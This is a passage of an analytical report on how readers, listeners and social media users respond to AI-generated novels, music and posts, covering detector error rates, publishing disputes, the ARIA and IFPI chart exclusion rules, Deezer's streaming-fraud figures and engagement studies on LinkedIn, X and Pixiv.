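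In early 2023, almost every novel in Chakrabarty's sample had no AI text. If successful novelists then began to use AI, their books would have left that group, and its average revenue could have fallen without any crowding. Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors in eight smaller Amazon subcategories and found that more than 40% of books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. The returning authors who had been most successful used AI least. If genre novelists behave the same way, the departures should have raised the average revenue of those who remained, so they are less likely to explain its fall.

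The extra books seem to have benefited readers modestly. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they suggested that the AI-era growth in books could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. A later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain from AI books as modest. It also replaces "quality" with "usage" in the title, which is a better name for a count of ratings. The growth in releases improved choice mainly in the middle of the market. In categories where releases grew faster, books ranked below each month's top 200 were more popular, but the top 200 were not.

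Comparing books by the same author can help show whether models are writing better, which the number of AI books and their total sales can't. In 2023, books with AI text received about 89% fewer ratings than other books released in the same month. Most of this gap reflects which authors use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was about 35% in 2023 and roughly 30% by 2025. Experience with AI didn't clearly explain the improvement, so they attribute it to better technology.

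This comparison avoids some problems with sales shares. Two books released in the same month face much the same competition, so crowding that affects both equally cancels out. The audience could still have changed, for instance if readers became better or worse at recognising AI text. Authors could also have started using AI differently, by writing the important chapters themselves and leaving the rest to a model.

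### How the detector works and where it errs

Both teams relied on Pangram, so their agreement about AI books isn't independent confirmation that the detector works. Pangram is a neural network trained on human and AI writing. It recognises patterns of wording but can't look up who wrote a text.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines a detector's false positive rate as the proportion of human texts it classifies as AI, and its false negative rate as the proportion of AI texts it classifies as human. The paper compares Pangram with two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, and an open-source one. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a newer version of Pangram, for which they cite a false positive rate of 0.04% and a false negative rate of 0.14%, from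 a test on 566,745 texts. In signal detection theory, these rates correspond to a d' above 6, compared with about 1 for the first group of invented judges in the previous section.

At such rates, a whole novel is much more likely than a single passage to contain a false flag. If Pangram divided a human-written novel into 300 passages and wrongly flagged each with a probability of 0.04%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 11%. Some of the novels with "light" AI text may therefore contain no AI text. A score above 25% would require more than 75 false flags, which independent errors would practically never produce.

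However, the errors may not be independent. An author whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could trigger the detector on page after page. The average error rate can therefore be low even if the detector nearly always gets a few authors wrong. Those authors would barely affect the averages for 14,419 novels, but an editor who uses the score to judge one manuscript may be dealing with one of them. Niumata reports in *The $2.5 Million Question* that the newsletter writer Kathleen Schmidt ran her own newsletter through Pangram and got a score of 80% AI, though she had written every word.

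Pangram detected AI in hardly any of the 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022 in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample. Almost all of them predate ChatGPT, so this is a useful check for false positives. But the people who wrote those books hadn't spent years reading chatbot prose or polishing sentences with AI tools, as some novelists in 2026 have.

Light editing with AI also makes detector scores hard to interpret, because a flagged passage may contain a person's ideas and most of that person's words. The Norwegian crime writer Jørn Lier Horst said that he had used ChatGPT for research and line edits on *Den siste saken*, a bestseller that another detector, Skrivera, scored at 72.5%. His publisher said he had broken no rules. Entangled Text's *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (2026), from a company that sells AI writing software, adds that Horst ran an article he had written in his own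 defence through the same detector and got 72%. These scores measure how much of the text the detector flagged, so an editor can't tell from them whether a model wrote the flagged passages or only tidied them.

### What Amazon's customers know

Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated content, including text that an AI tool created and the author then edited heavily. They don't have to report AI assistance with their own writing. Reimers and Waldfogel note that Amazon doesn't pass this information on to customers. Amazon also limits how many books an author can upload in a day. The Guardian reported in 2023 that the limit was three, which would still allow more than 1,000 a year.

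The sales figures therefore mostly reflect the choices of readers who had not been told about any AI use. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this lack of disclosure may have helped AI novels, though they had no data to test it. Publishers, prize juries and newspapers have since begun to ask whether novels were written with AI, and several cases suggest how much the answer can affect a book's prospects.

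Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. According to The Washington Times (2026), it had good reviews at first and thousands of ratings on Goodreads before many readers began to suspect AI. The AI detector Pangram had scored the book at 78%. In March 2026, a day after the New York Times presented its evidence to Hachette, the publisher cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one. Ballard denies using AI to write the book. She said that an editor had used AI to revise the self-published version and that she was seeking legal action, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report. Whoever is right, readers who enjoyed the novel in 2025 and readers who rejected it in 2026 were responding to a similar text with different beliefs about its origin.

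Fourteen publishers bid for Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and a Macmillan imprint won with an offer reported to be between $2 million and $2.5 million. His agents withdrew the book on 29 July 2026, before publication. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that the agency could no longer substantiate what Falade had told it about AI. Falade says that he used AI only for research, as The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) reports, and argues that the cancellation was racially motivated. He has offered dated drafts, notes and messages as evidence. Even though the sale collapsed, the bids are good evidence that the manuscript appealed to experienced editors. They are evidence of AI's writing ability only if AI wrote a substantial part of the book, which nobody has established.

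An author who wrote every word of a novel may have no way to prove it to a publisher, even with drafts and notes. In November 2026, the agent for a romance called *Wild Horse Country* withdrew it after a British publisher scanned it with Pangram, although the author could show 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the author denies using AI and is taking legal advice, while foreign deals are being undone. Kathleen Schmidt asked why Pangram had flagged the novel if two other detectors hadn't. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) points out that a writer can use AI at every stage of revision, so drafts don't rule it out. Software that records typing doesn't rule it out either, since a person can type out a chatbot's text by hand.

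Literary prizes face the same problem. Holloway lists the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize among the disputes over AI, and WIRED described a short-story prize winner who denied using it. In October 2026, Thélyson Orélien's novel dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, over separate allegations of AI use and plagiarism. Orélien had been gathering evidence that he hadn't used AI, but Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that he gave up and that sales slowed.

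### Whether AI has written a bestseller

Suspicion of AI use doesn't always stop a book from selling. H. M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth* was a self-published success before Simon & Schuster's Scarlett Press brought it out in hardcover on 28 July 2026. Warner's *Book Publishing Doesn’t Know What It Thinks About AI* recounts that, the day before, The Atlantic published an article asserting that Wolfe wrote it with AI assistance. The allegation relied on results from Pangram, which suggested that AI had generated part of the book. Wolfe denies it, and the publisher stood by the book. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) collected videos by readers who called the article a witch hunt, and at least one urged others to buy the novel.

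In August, *Daggermouth* was number one in hardcover fiction on the Publishers Weekly list, which Associated Press' *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026) reproduces. It was number ten on a list from independent bookshops for the week ending 2 August (Authorlink, 2026). The two lists count sales in different shops, so their reference audiences differ. Neither is the New York Times list named in Grace's surveys.

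If Pangram is right, a novel that AI partly wrote has topped a national bestseller list, which might meet the milestone under some readings. The ranking is no evidence about AI if Wolfe is right, and further sales can't show who is.

No book with acknowledged AI authorship appears to have reached the New York Times list by early December 2026. Manifold's question required a public claim of AI authorship, and making one has become riskier. An author who admits that a model wrote a novel risks losing an agent, a publisher and a place on a prize list. From 2027, Norway's arts council will also refuse to buy or fund some books under new rules on AI. The first acknowledged AI bestseller could therefore come years after the first actual one, and the delay would depend more on what publishers accept than on how well models write.

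## Music charts and the rules about what may enter them

Songs by acknowledged AI acts have entered several music charts, while no book by an acknowledged AI author appears to have made the New York Times bestseller list. The music charts count different things, and some are much easier to enter than others.

### What each song did to chart

In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, a virtual country act, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The chart counts paid downloads, which are now a small business; streaming makes up 84% of US recorded-music revenue, according to YouTube. AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI music, reports that roughly 3,000 sales were enough for number one. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) reports that about a thousand are enough to enter the chart. At around a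 dollar per download, an act's own promoters could buy the top position for about $3,000. ArtistDirect describes the song as AI-generated, but that description doesn't specify how much of the writing a person did.

Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics for Xania Monet, an animated singer. According to *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts*, Jones makes the songs with Suno, a service that generates finished recordings, and with some help from other people. One of the songs, "Let Go, Let Go", reached number three on Billboard's Hot Gospel Songs. The music blog DJROBBLOG (2025) describes Monet as the first AI act to enter a Billboard chart with real radio airplay.

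Airplay charts track what radio stations broadcast, so they depend more on the people who choose the music than on the people who hear it. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* reports that Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, claimed 1.6 million fans a week were listening to one of her songs and complained that the radio company iHeartMedia wouldn't play AI-generated music. Such a policy would keep the song off that company's stations however much listeners liked it.

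Entering the Hot 100, Billboard's main US singles chart, requires broader success because the chart combines streams, sales and radio play. A data account with a good record predicted that "I Run", a dance track by HAVEN, would enter in the low 60s in November 2025, but it never appeared. DJROBBLOG at first suggested that Billboard wanted to reserve the chart for human artists, then added a statement in which Billboard said it had withheld the song because of a legal dispute. Streaming services had also removed it. The song's producer, Harrison Walker, confirmed using AI but says the female-sounding vocal is his own voice, heavily altered. Even at its predicted position, "I Run" would have missed the Top 40, the milestone in Grace's surveys.

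The Hot 100's formula also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Saving Country Music reports that Billboard counted three free streams as one paid stream, and planned to change the ratio to 2.5 to one in January 2026. Three million free streams would then count as 1.2 million paid ones instead of 1 million. YouTube, which wanted Billboard to count all streams equally, stopped supplying its data after 16 January. A song with most of its audience on YouTube could therefore have fallen on the chart that month even if its audience hadn't shrunk.

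### A synthetic performance of a famous song

The Australian producer Josh Fawaz had a longer success with a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer". On 24 August 2026, it was number four in its 16th week on the Australian Recording Industry Association's top 20 singles by Australian artists, after peaking at number two (ARIA, 2026). Because that chart includes only Australian artists, the cover didn't have to outsell songs by Taylor Swift or Madonna. On ARIA's dance chart that week, however, it was 14 places above a new song by Madonna and Kylie Minogue, according to Information Age's *ARIA bans AI generated music from Australian charts*.

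ARIA counts sales and streams within Australia and converts streams into an equivalent number of sales. It doesn't publish the total behind each chart position. Waworuntu (2026) reports in *AI Madonna rework was #1 on Australian radio charts* that the song had more than 38 million Spotify streams by 21 July. That figure isn't limited to Australia.

AI generated the vocals and drums, according to the credits that Fawaz updated in July. Madonna and Patrick Leonard wrote the song, which was famous decades before Suno existed. The cover's success is good evidence that many people will play a synthetic performance, but very little evidence about whether AI can write a song they would like.

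The cover also spent four weeks at number one on Australian radio. It had entered that chart at number 30, with 98 plays in a week on the Nova network (Tuskan, *Josh Fawaz answers radio's 'Prayer'*, 2026). Taylor Swift replaced it at number one in July by gaining 134 plays, a rise of 17.8%, which implies a total of about 890 (Tuskan, *Stella Lefty finds her way to 'Boston'*, 2026). A few people who choose music for large networks can therefore decide which song is number one. They don't seem to have minded the AI credits, since The Music found that the song's radio plays rose by 2% after Fawaz added them, though listeners may never have seen the credits.

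### From one exclusion in Sweden to an international rule

In January 2026, the folk-pop song "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I Know, You're Not Mine") topped Spotify's rankings in Sweden. Its singer, Jacub, turned out to be an AI creation, and Sweden's official chart excluded the song. Milmo (2026), in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts*, describes the song as only partly AI-made. The two rankings treated it differently even though their audiences must have overlapped heavily.

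A wider rule followed in the summer. On 29 July, Sony Music, Universal Music Group, Warner Music Group and several smaller companies proposed principles for AI recordings on charts. The next day IFPI (2026), the recording industry's international trade body, announced that it would apply them. A recording that uses generative AI has to meet six criteria:

- The AI service is "properly authorised and lawful".
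- The recording is "substantially human made".
- It raises no concerns about manipulation.
- It complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights.
- Its release doesn't breach the AI service's terms.
- Streaming services and other outlets tell consumers about the AI use, in line with any law or industry standard on labelling.

Charts must exclude a recording if there is "reason to believe" it fails any of these. IFPI applied the principles to 11 chart programmes it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is also working with 24 national programmes, including those in Sweden, Australia, Germany, France and South Korea.

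ARIA's Charts Code of Practice (2026) excludes recordings that are "not substantially human created", including those in which AI generates "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements". The rule took effect with the chart dated 31 August 2026. *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that ARIA's statement limits eligibility to tracks where "humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments".

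ARIA also published answers to common questions, which Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts* summarises. A track is ineligible if its lead vocal or any key instrumental part is AI-generated. It may use AI backing vocals under a human lead, AI mastering, AI drum machines and AI instrument sounds that a person plays. For now, ARIA has left out IFPI's requirement for an authorised AI service because licensing is still changing quickly.

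Applied to the songs above, and to one invented case, the test gives these likely results:

| Recording | Who wrote it | Lead vocal | Eligible under ARIA's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xania Monet, "Let Go, Let Go" | Jones wrote the words | AI | No |
| HAVEN, "I Run" | Unclear | Walker's voice, heavily altered, by his account | Unclear |
| Josh Fawaz, "Like a Prayer" | Madonna and Leonard | AI | No |
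| A human band playing a song by a chatbot (invented) | AI | Human | No, but hard to detect |

Hypebot's guest article *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) discusses the invented case. It appeared five days before ARIA's announcement and objected that the new rules ignored AI-assisted writing. ARIA's statement does cover writing, but it separates "AI-Generated" from "AI-Assisted" recordings using an industry labelling standard, and the definitions in ARIA's news item of 10 July 2026 mostly concern performance. Under these definitions, a recording can be "AI-Assisted" if people created most of it and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments. A band could plausibly give that label to its recording of a song written by a chatbot.

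Neither Billboard nor the UK's Official Charts Company is on IFPI's list, but a chart can still restrict AI music under its own rules. Billboard had no formal AI rule in late 2025, and no general ban appears to have followed. It has concentrated instead on identifying AI songs, using a detector from the French streaming service Deezer. Luminate, which supplies the data for Billboard's charts, plans to show its customers "AI Generated" labels later in 2026, according to RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?*.

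### What a missing song can tell a researcher

Under ARIA's rule, a wholly AI-generated song cannot chart, however popular it is. The absence of such songs from the chart in 2027 will therefore be no evidence about whether AI can make music that people like, or whether listeners have tired of AI music. The answer to a forecasting question about an AI song reaching the ARIA top 40 would depend mostly on whether ARIA keeps and enforces its rule.

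The remaining chart positions are also harder to interpret. If ARIA removes the song at number four, every song below it moves up one place without gaining any listeners. An undeclared, undetected AI song would look like a human success. Under the rules it announced on 25 August 2026, ARIA can also remove songs retrospectively, adjust their positions, and withdraw awards. Researchers using a corrected archive of the 2026 charts could therefore miss songs that appeared in the original versions, so they need dated copies.

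A song's position on a chart that admits only AI music doesn't indicate how it would do against human-made songs, because it has been ranked only against other AI songs. AI Musicpreneur reports that the Sonic Intelligence Academy planned to launch such a chart, a weekly Top 100, on 30 January 2026.

Streaming data can fill part of the gap because the excluded songs are still available. Barnett (2026) notes in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* that streaming platforms have kept AI tracks and will continue to profit from them. For example, platform data can show how popular Jacub's song is when an official chart can't.

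### Uploads, plays and genuine plays on Deezer

Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* collects Deezer's unusually detailed figures on AI music. In June 2026, Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from 75,000 in its April report and 10,000 in January 2025. On peak days in June, these tracks made up more than half of all new uploads. Yet they accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays of such tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent.

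If the 85% figure still held in June 2026, genuine plays of AI tracks would be 15% of a total that made up 1% to 3% of all plays on Deezer, or between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from two years, and "up to 85%" means that the genuine share could be larger. On this estimate, the same music is more than half of the supply, a few per cent of all plays, and less than half a per cent if only its genuine plays are counted.

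The three figures differ because they measure different things. Uploads depend on how cheaply people can make and distribute songs, and a song counts even if nobody likes it. Total plays include plays by bots as well as listeners. A fraudster can upload thousands of tracks and have software play each one a modest number of times, which earns royalties without making any one track conspicuous. Genuine plays come closest to showing what people choose to hear, but they still include songs that a playlist started automatically.

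Changes in fraud can also hide changes in listening. AI Musicpreneur puts the fraudulent share of plays at 70% in 2024 and 85% in 2025. At those rates, an AI catalogue with 1 million plays in each year would have gone from 300,000 genuine plays to 150,000, and a researcher who saw only the total would have missed the drop.

None of these shares measures how much listeners like a typical AI song compared with a typical human one, because uploads are all new, while plays are spread across the catalogue, including decades of old favourites. New songs by people would also have a much smaller share of plays than of uploads. A fairer comparison would take AI and human tracks from the same week and count each track's genuine plays over its first 90 days, much as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with novels on Amazon. Deezer would also have to separate fully AI-generated tracks from mixed cases such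 as Fawaz's cover, in which a person may have done much of the work.

### Whether charts should exclude AI songs

Supporters of the rules argue that they protect charts from fraud, discourage the use of unlicensed AI services, and preserve opportunities for human musicians. Deezer's figures make the concern about fraud reasonable, but ARIA's code has a separate clause against manipulated sales and streams, which ARIA could enforce without excluding any song that people really play. A ban on AI-generated songs may make fraud less rewarding, but fraud alone can't justify removing a song with a genuine audience, which Jacub's may have had.

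Licensing also explains only part of IFPI's eligibility rule. The three largest record companies sued Suno and its rival Udio in 2024 for training on their recordings without permission, and some have since reached agreements with one or both services. IFPI's requirement for an authorised service addresses this complaint. But a song made entirely with a fully licensed service would still be ineligible, because people hadn't made most of it.

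The strongest argument for the "substantially human made" test concerns human musicians. Each AI song on a chart keeps another song out, and ARIA argues that this matters to artists who already face "the most crowded market in history". Victoria Oakley, IFPI's chief executive, says that charts should celebrate human artistry as well as track sales. If a chart is partly a prize for musicians, its organisers can reasonably restrict it to them, as the Grammy Awards have allowed only human creators to be nominated since 2023.

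The main argument against the rules is that a chart should record what people play. Under the first clause of ARIA's code, the purpose of its charts is "to accurately report on music consumption in Australia". Charts have always needed eligibility rules, and ARIA's exclude free promotional copies and generally count four copies in one purchase as a single sale. Those rules remove transactions that would exaggerate how many people chose a record, whereas the AI rule can remove a record that many people did choose. Even if that makes a chart position a better prize, it makes the chart a worse measure of listening.

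Excluding AI music from charts may benefit record companies, which compete with it for listeners. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) points out that many charts belong to record-industry trade groups or depend on record companies as clients. ARIA does let artists appeal an exclusion, first to its chart committee and then to its board, which includes representatives of independent labels and artists.

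Enforcing these rules may be the hardest part. Catherine Strong, a sociologist of popular music at RMIT University, told Information Age that the Australian system relies on self-reporting and that detection keeps getting harder. She doubts the rule will do much to discourage people from making excluded songs, because those songs can still earn royalties. Complete Music Update says that checking whether artists used authorised services would require a list of every tool used to make a recording, and that the music industry has licensed only a small minority of AI services.

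Chart compilers can't expect to settle these cases by ear. In a listening test by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of participants couldn't tell AI-generated music from music made with traditional digital tools, according to DJROBBLOG. The meaning of that figure depends on how the test was scored. If participants hear three songs and must classify all of them correctly to pass, a person who guesses will fail 87.5% of the time. A person who calls every song human will always fail if even one is AI-made, however well that person can hear the difference. The result is reasonable evidence that AI recordings can pass as human in a short test, but it can't show whether people would choose to play them again.

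Saving Country Music suggested that Billboard could at least disclose which songs on its charts are AI-generated. A chart that labelled these songs and excluded only fraudulent plays would still record what people listened to, and readers could see how human artists had done. But the labels would depend on accurate declarations or detection, and human musicians would not regain the places that AI songs had taken.

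## Engagement on social media

AI-assisted posts appear in the same social media feeds as other posts, usually without a label, and the platform counts the responses to both. These responses are called *engagement*. Depending on the platform and the researcher, engagement can include likes and other reactions, comments, shares, and the time people spend viewing a post.

### What engagement leaves out

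A post's engagement depends on how many people see it as well as on how they respond:

engagement = views × responses per view

A post with 100 likes may have had 1,000 views or 100,000. The platform's ranking software strongly influences views, and researchers outside the company often have only the total number of responses.

A response to a post can reflect endorsement, disagreement, correction, curiosity, entertainment or coordinated amplification (Rushing, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness*). A comment calling a picture fake adds as much to the total as one calling it beautiful. Engagement therefore doesn't show whether people approve of a post or believe it, or even whether the responding accounts belong to people.

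### AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn

*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) examined 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published by 420,288 authors from June 2025 to February 2026. The team measured engagement by counting reactions and comments, because it had no data on shares or viewing time. It scored each post from 0 to 1 with EditLens, a detector that estimates how heavily AI generated or edited a text. The average score was 0.504.

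Popular authors get more engagement whatever they write, so the team compared posts by the same author. This was possible for 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts had 1.5% more engagement and 1.9% more comments. The effect is small, since the median post had 76 reactions and comments, and 1.5% of that is about one. If the pattern held across the whole scale, a post with a score of 1 would have about 16% more engagement than one with a score of 0.

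The team also followed 44,936 authors over time by dividing each author's posting period into two halves of equal length. The table shows how the averages changed from the first half to the second.

| Author's average AI score | Authors | Engagement per post | Comments per post | Words per post | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by at least 0.1 | 6,616 | +5.6% | +7.9% | +6.8% | +10.7% |
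| Changed by less than 0.02 | 9,460 | +1.9% | +1.2% | +1.3% | −5.7% |
| Fell by at least 0.1 | 6,314 | −6.4% | −10.7% | −4.1% | +4.5% |

Authors who raised their AI use gained 5.6% per post, but those whose use barely changed also gained a little, so the difference between the groups was 3.7%. When the team included authors with only two or three posts, the difference shrank to 0.9%, which could easily be chance. The result was more consistent for authors whose scores fell, who lost 8% to 10% relative to the unchanged group in every sample.

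These authors may not have decided to use more or less AI. The first group's average score rose from 0.41 to 0.58, the last group's fell from 0.58 to 0.41, and the two groups are almost the same size. Variation from post to post would produce roughly this pattern, since the median author in this analysis had only seven posts. If so, the comparison over time mostly repeats the comparison between posts by the same author. The evidence that AI makes people post more is mixed, because authors whose scores fell also posted more often.

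### Longer posts with fewer links

Wu and colleagues then looked for features of AI-assisted posts that readers responded to. They measured ten features: length, links, bulleted lines, emoji, hashtags, positive or negative tone, a question at the end, and requests to comment, share or follow. For each feature, they multiplied its association with the AI score by its association with engagement.

Length accounted for about 60% of the total association of 0.152 between AI score and engagement. On a logarithmic scale, going from an AI score of 0 to 1 raised length by 0.291, and each unit of length raised engagement by 0.31, giving a product of about 0.09. Links accounted for another 34%, because posts with a link had 17% less engagement and AI-assisted posts contained fewer of them. The requests and closing questions together accounted for about 5%, while formatting and tone had small effects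 in the opposite direction. All ten features together accounted for 92.4% of the association. The remainder was too small to distinguish from zero, although AI-assisted posts still had slightly more comments than their features would predict.

The study is good evidence that people respond to AI-assisted posts at least as much as to other posts by the same authors. The AI-assisted posts had the advantage of being longer and having fewer links, and readers either recognised AI writing too rarely or disliked it too little to cancel that advantage. But the study offers little evidence that AI writes better sentences than these authors do. According to the study's model, an author who wrote longer posts and left out the links could have gained nearly as much without AI.

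AI makes a long post almost as easy to produce as a short one, so an author deciding whether to use AI could reasonably count length as part of what the tool provides. But length is a problem for a researcher comparing two models, because the model that writes more words could score higher even if its writing is worse.

Requests for comments cause a similar problem. In one of the team's examples, the author offers to send something to anyone who comments "TRUST". Posts with such requests had about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, after allowing for the other features, but only about 8% more reactions. Many of these commenters presumably wanted what the author was offering, so their comments are weak evidence of how well the post was written.

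As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the study is observational. An author might use AI mainly for important posts, such as product launches, which would attract attention anyway. The detector also mistakenly classified 6.6% of LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, compared with 23.2% of recent posts classified as AI-generated, so false positives could make up to a quarter of the recent posts classified this way. Comparing posts by the same author doesn't fully solve this, because a person's formal announcements may resemble AI text more than their casual remarks do.

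Nine months of data can't show how readers will respond once most posts are long and have no links. Some of the advantage may come from standing out, which would become harder as more posts adopted the same style. Readers might also learn to skip such posts. The team's method for following authors subtracted the average engagement in each calendar week, reasonably, because recent posts had had less time to collect reactions. But if the spread of these posts had lowered engagement for everyone, the adjustment would have hidden that fall.

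### Disliking "slop" and still clicking on it

People's stated opinions of AI content are less favourable than their clicks suggest. Wu and colleagues cite a June 2026 survey by the research company Gartner in which 49% of US consumers said generative AI had lowered the quality of content. CNN reported in October 2026 that LinkedIn had begun to act against AI-written posts, and users can now report "AI slop", a common name for low-quality AI content.

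*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) examines what people mean by "AI slop", using 516 posts and comments that contain the phrase. They came from six Reddit communities and date from January 2023 to October 2025. Each could fall under several themes. The most common, with 305 mentions, was that the content was defective, with distorted bodies, stories that made no sense, cruelty or false claims. Others complained that platforms kept recommending it (110) or described ways of resisting it (103). But 80 mentions concerned entertainment, including people who found the videos funny or called them a guilty pleasure. Because everyone in the sample had used the phrase "AI slop", the counts don't measure how common each view is among social media users in general.

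AI-generated content may attract both complaints and clicks because they come from different people. A survey counts each respondent once, whereas a small number of enthusiasts can supply a large share of the likes. Li and Banks describe an AI video about a heartbroken ginger cat that had 186.5 million views, but most people could still dislike such videos. Complaints can also raise engagement because, as Li and Banks point out, people who share a post to mock it or argue beneath it may help it spread.

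The word "slop" makes AI content as a category look worse than the individual posts and videos in it. Some of the Reddit users defended AI videos they liked by saying that these weren't slop. People who make this exception for every AI video they enjoy will keep a low opinion of the category, however many they enjoy. Many people also don't know that a post they liked involved AI, because most LinkedIn authors who use it don't say so.

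A person can enjoy a work while judging it to be shallow. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, asked 101 people to compare short stories by GPT-4o with prize-winning competition stories on the same themes. Participants didn't know which was which. They chose a definition of "kitsch" from four options and said which story in each pair was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. Those who defined kitsch as emotionally charged judged the AI story kitschier 85% of the time, but participants as a whole preferred the AI story 67% of the time.

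People who defined kitsch as easy and accessible were more likely to enjoy the AI story if they thought it kitschier (80%) than if they didn't (52%). People who defined kitsch as bad art were less likely to enjoy the story if they thought it kitschier (29%, compared with 91%). "Kitsch" can therefore be praise or criticism depending on who uses it, and "slop" may work in a similar way.

Klinge and colleagues tested at most ten pairs of stories per person, so they couldn't show whether people would still enjoy the stories after reading hundreds. Many of the Reddit complaints were about repetition, such as feeds full of the same cats and plots. Someone can like one of these videos and still resent a feed that contains little else. Engagement with each post could therefore stay high for some time while satisfaction with the platform falls. A developer who used likes to track whether people were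 tiring of AI content might not notice the problem until they began to leave.

### AI images among viral posts on X

The LinkedIn data cover nine months of text. A longer record for images and video comes from Community Notes, a system on X in which users write notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used it to build CONVEX, a dataset of 66,135 image posts and 86,131 video posts that had received notes. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into real media with a false caption, edited media, and AI-generated media. About 16% of the images and 13% of the videos were AI-generated.

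They called a post viral if its total of likes, reposts and replies was in the top 1% for its month, counting images and videos separately. They then calculated

virality share = AI share of viral posts / AI share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a type of post goes viral as often as expected from the number of such posts. The average was 1.56 for AI images and 1.25 for AI videos, compared with 0.91 and 0.97 for real media with false captions. AI posts were over-represented among viral posts in most months from 2023 to January 2026, with peaks in mid-2024 and mid-2025.

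The peaks probably mean little. The dataset has at most about 2,000 image posts a month on average, so only about 20 count as viral. Three of those would be AI images at a virality share of 1, and five at 1.56, so one or two popular pictures could produce a large swing. The average over the whole period is more reliable, and it shows no clear sign that AI images lost their advantage as they became more common. However, the measure compares types of post within each month, so it would not detect a fall in attention that affected all of them equally.

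The sample also contains only posts that somebody flagged as misleading, so the results can't show how AI images perform against ordinary photographs, or how harmless AI art performs. AI images may also look more viral than they are. They took longer to get their first note (a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 for falsely captioned images), perhaps because people find them harder to recognise. If an AI image needs a large audience before anyone spots it, unpopular ones will often be missing from the data. All six automated detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested caught a smaller share of the AI images from late 2025 than of those from early 2023, so this problem may be growing.

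Compared with other misleading posts, AI posts also attracted more likes relative to reposts and replies. A measure based on likes would therefore favour AI images more than one based on replies would.

### Responses from automated accounts

Software can like, share and comment on posts as well as write them. On the music service Deezer, as the previous section described, up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. There appears to be no comparable figure for engagement with AI posts on LinkedIn or X. Some of the Reddit users in Li and Banks's study suspected that bots were inflating the likes on AI videos, and one reported finding the same comment from the same account under two videos, with thousands of likes. Li and Banks didn't check these suspicions.

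Researchers can't identify automated responses just by checking whether engagement rises and falls naturally. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. Each time a post's age doubled, its rate of new comments roughly halved. Earlier research had found nearly the same pattern among people on Twitter. A few posts on Moltbook also stayed popular for much longer than the rest, as happens on human networks.

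Automated accounts would distort a comparison only if they responded to AI and human posts at different rates. This could easily happen if, for example, the people who mass-produce AI videos also buy likes for them. The LinkedIn totals include every reaction and comment, including any from automated accounts, so they don't show whether this happened.

### Following one platform as AI posts spread

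To find out whether audiences adapt, researchers would need to track responses to AI posts on one platform from when such posts were rare until they were common. No published study appears to have done this fully. The closest is *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2024), which examines Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site that has required artists to declare AI-generated work since October 2022. Its dataset contains 15.2 million works from January 2022 to early January 2024, 16% of them tagged as AI-generated.

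Between October 2022 and May 2023, the weekly peak in new works rose from about 130,000 to 200,000. Total comments stayed about the same, so the average work received roughly a third fewer. AI works attracted about 12% of comments in 2023, about 20% of views, and 32% of bookmarks in April of that year. Their share of bookmarks was close to their share of new works, while their share of views was about eight percentage points lower. A researcher could therefore conclude that people liked AI works as much as other works, or much less, depending on which response the researcher counted.

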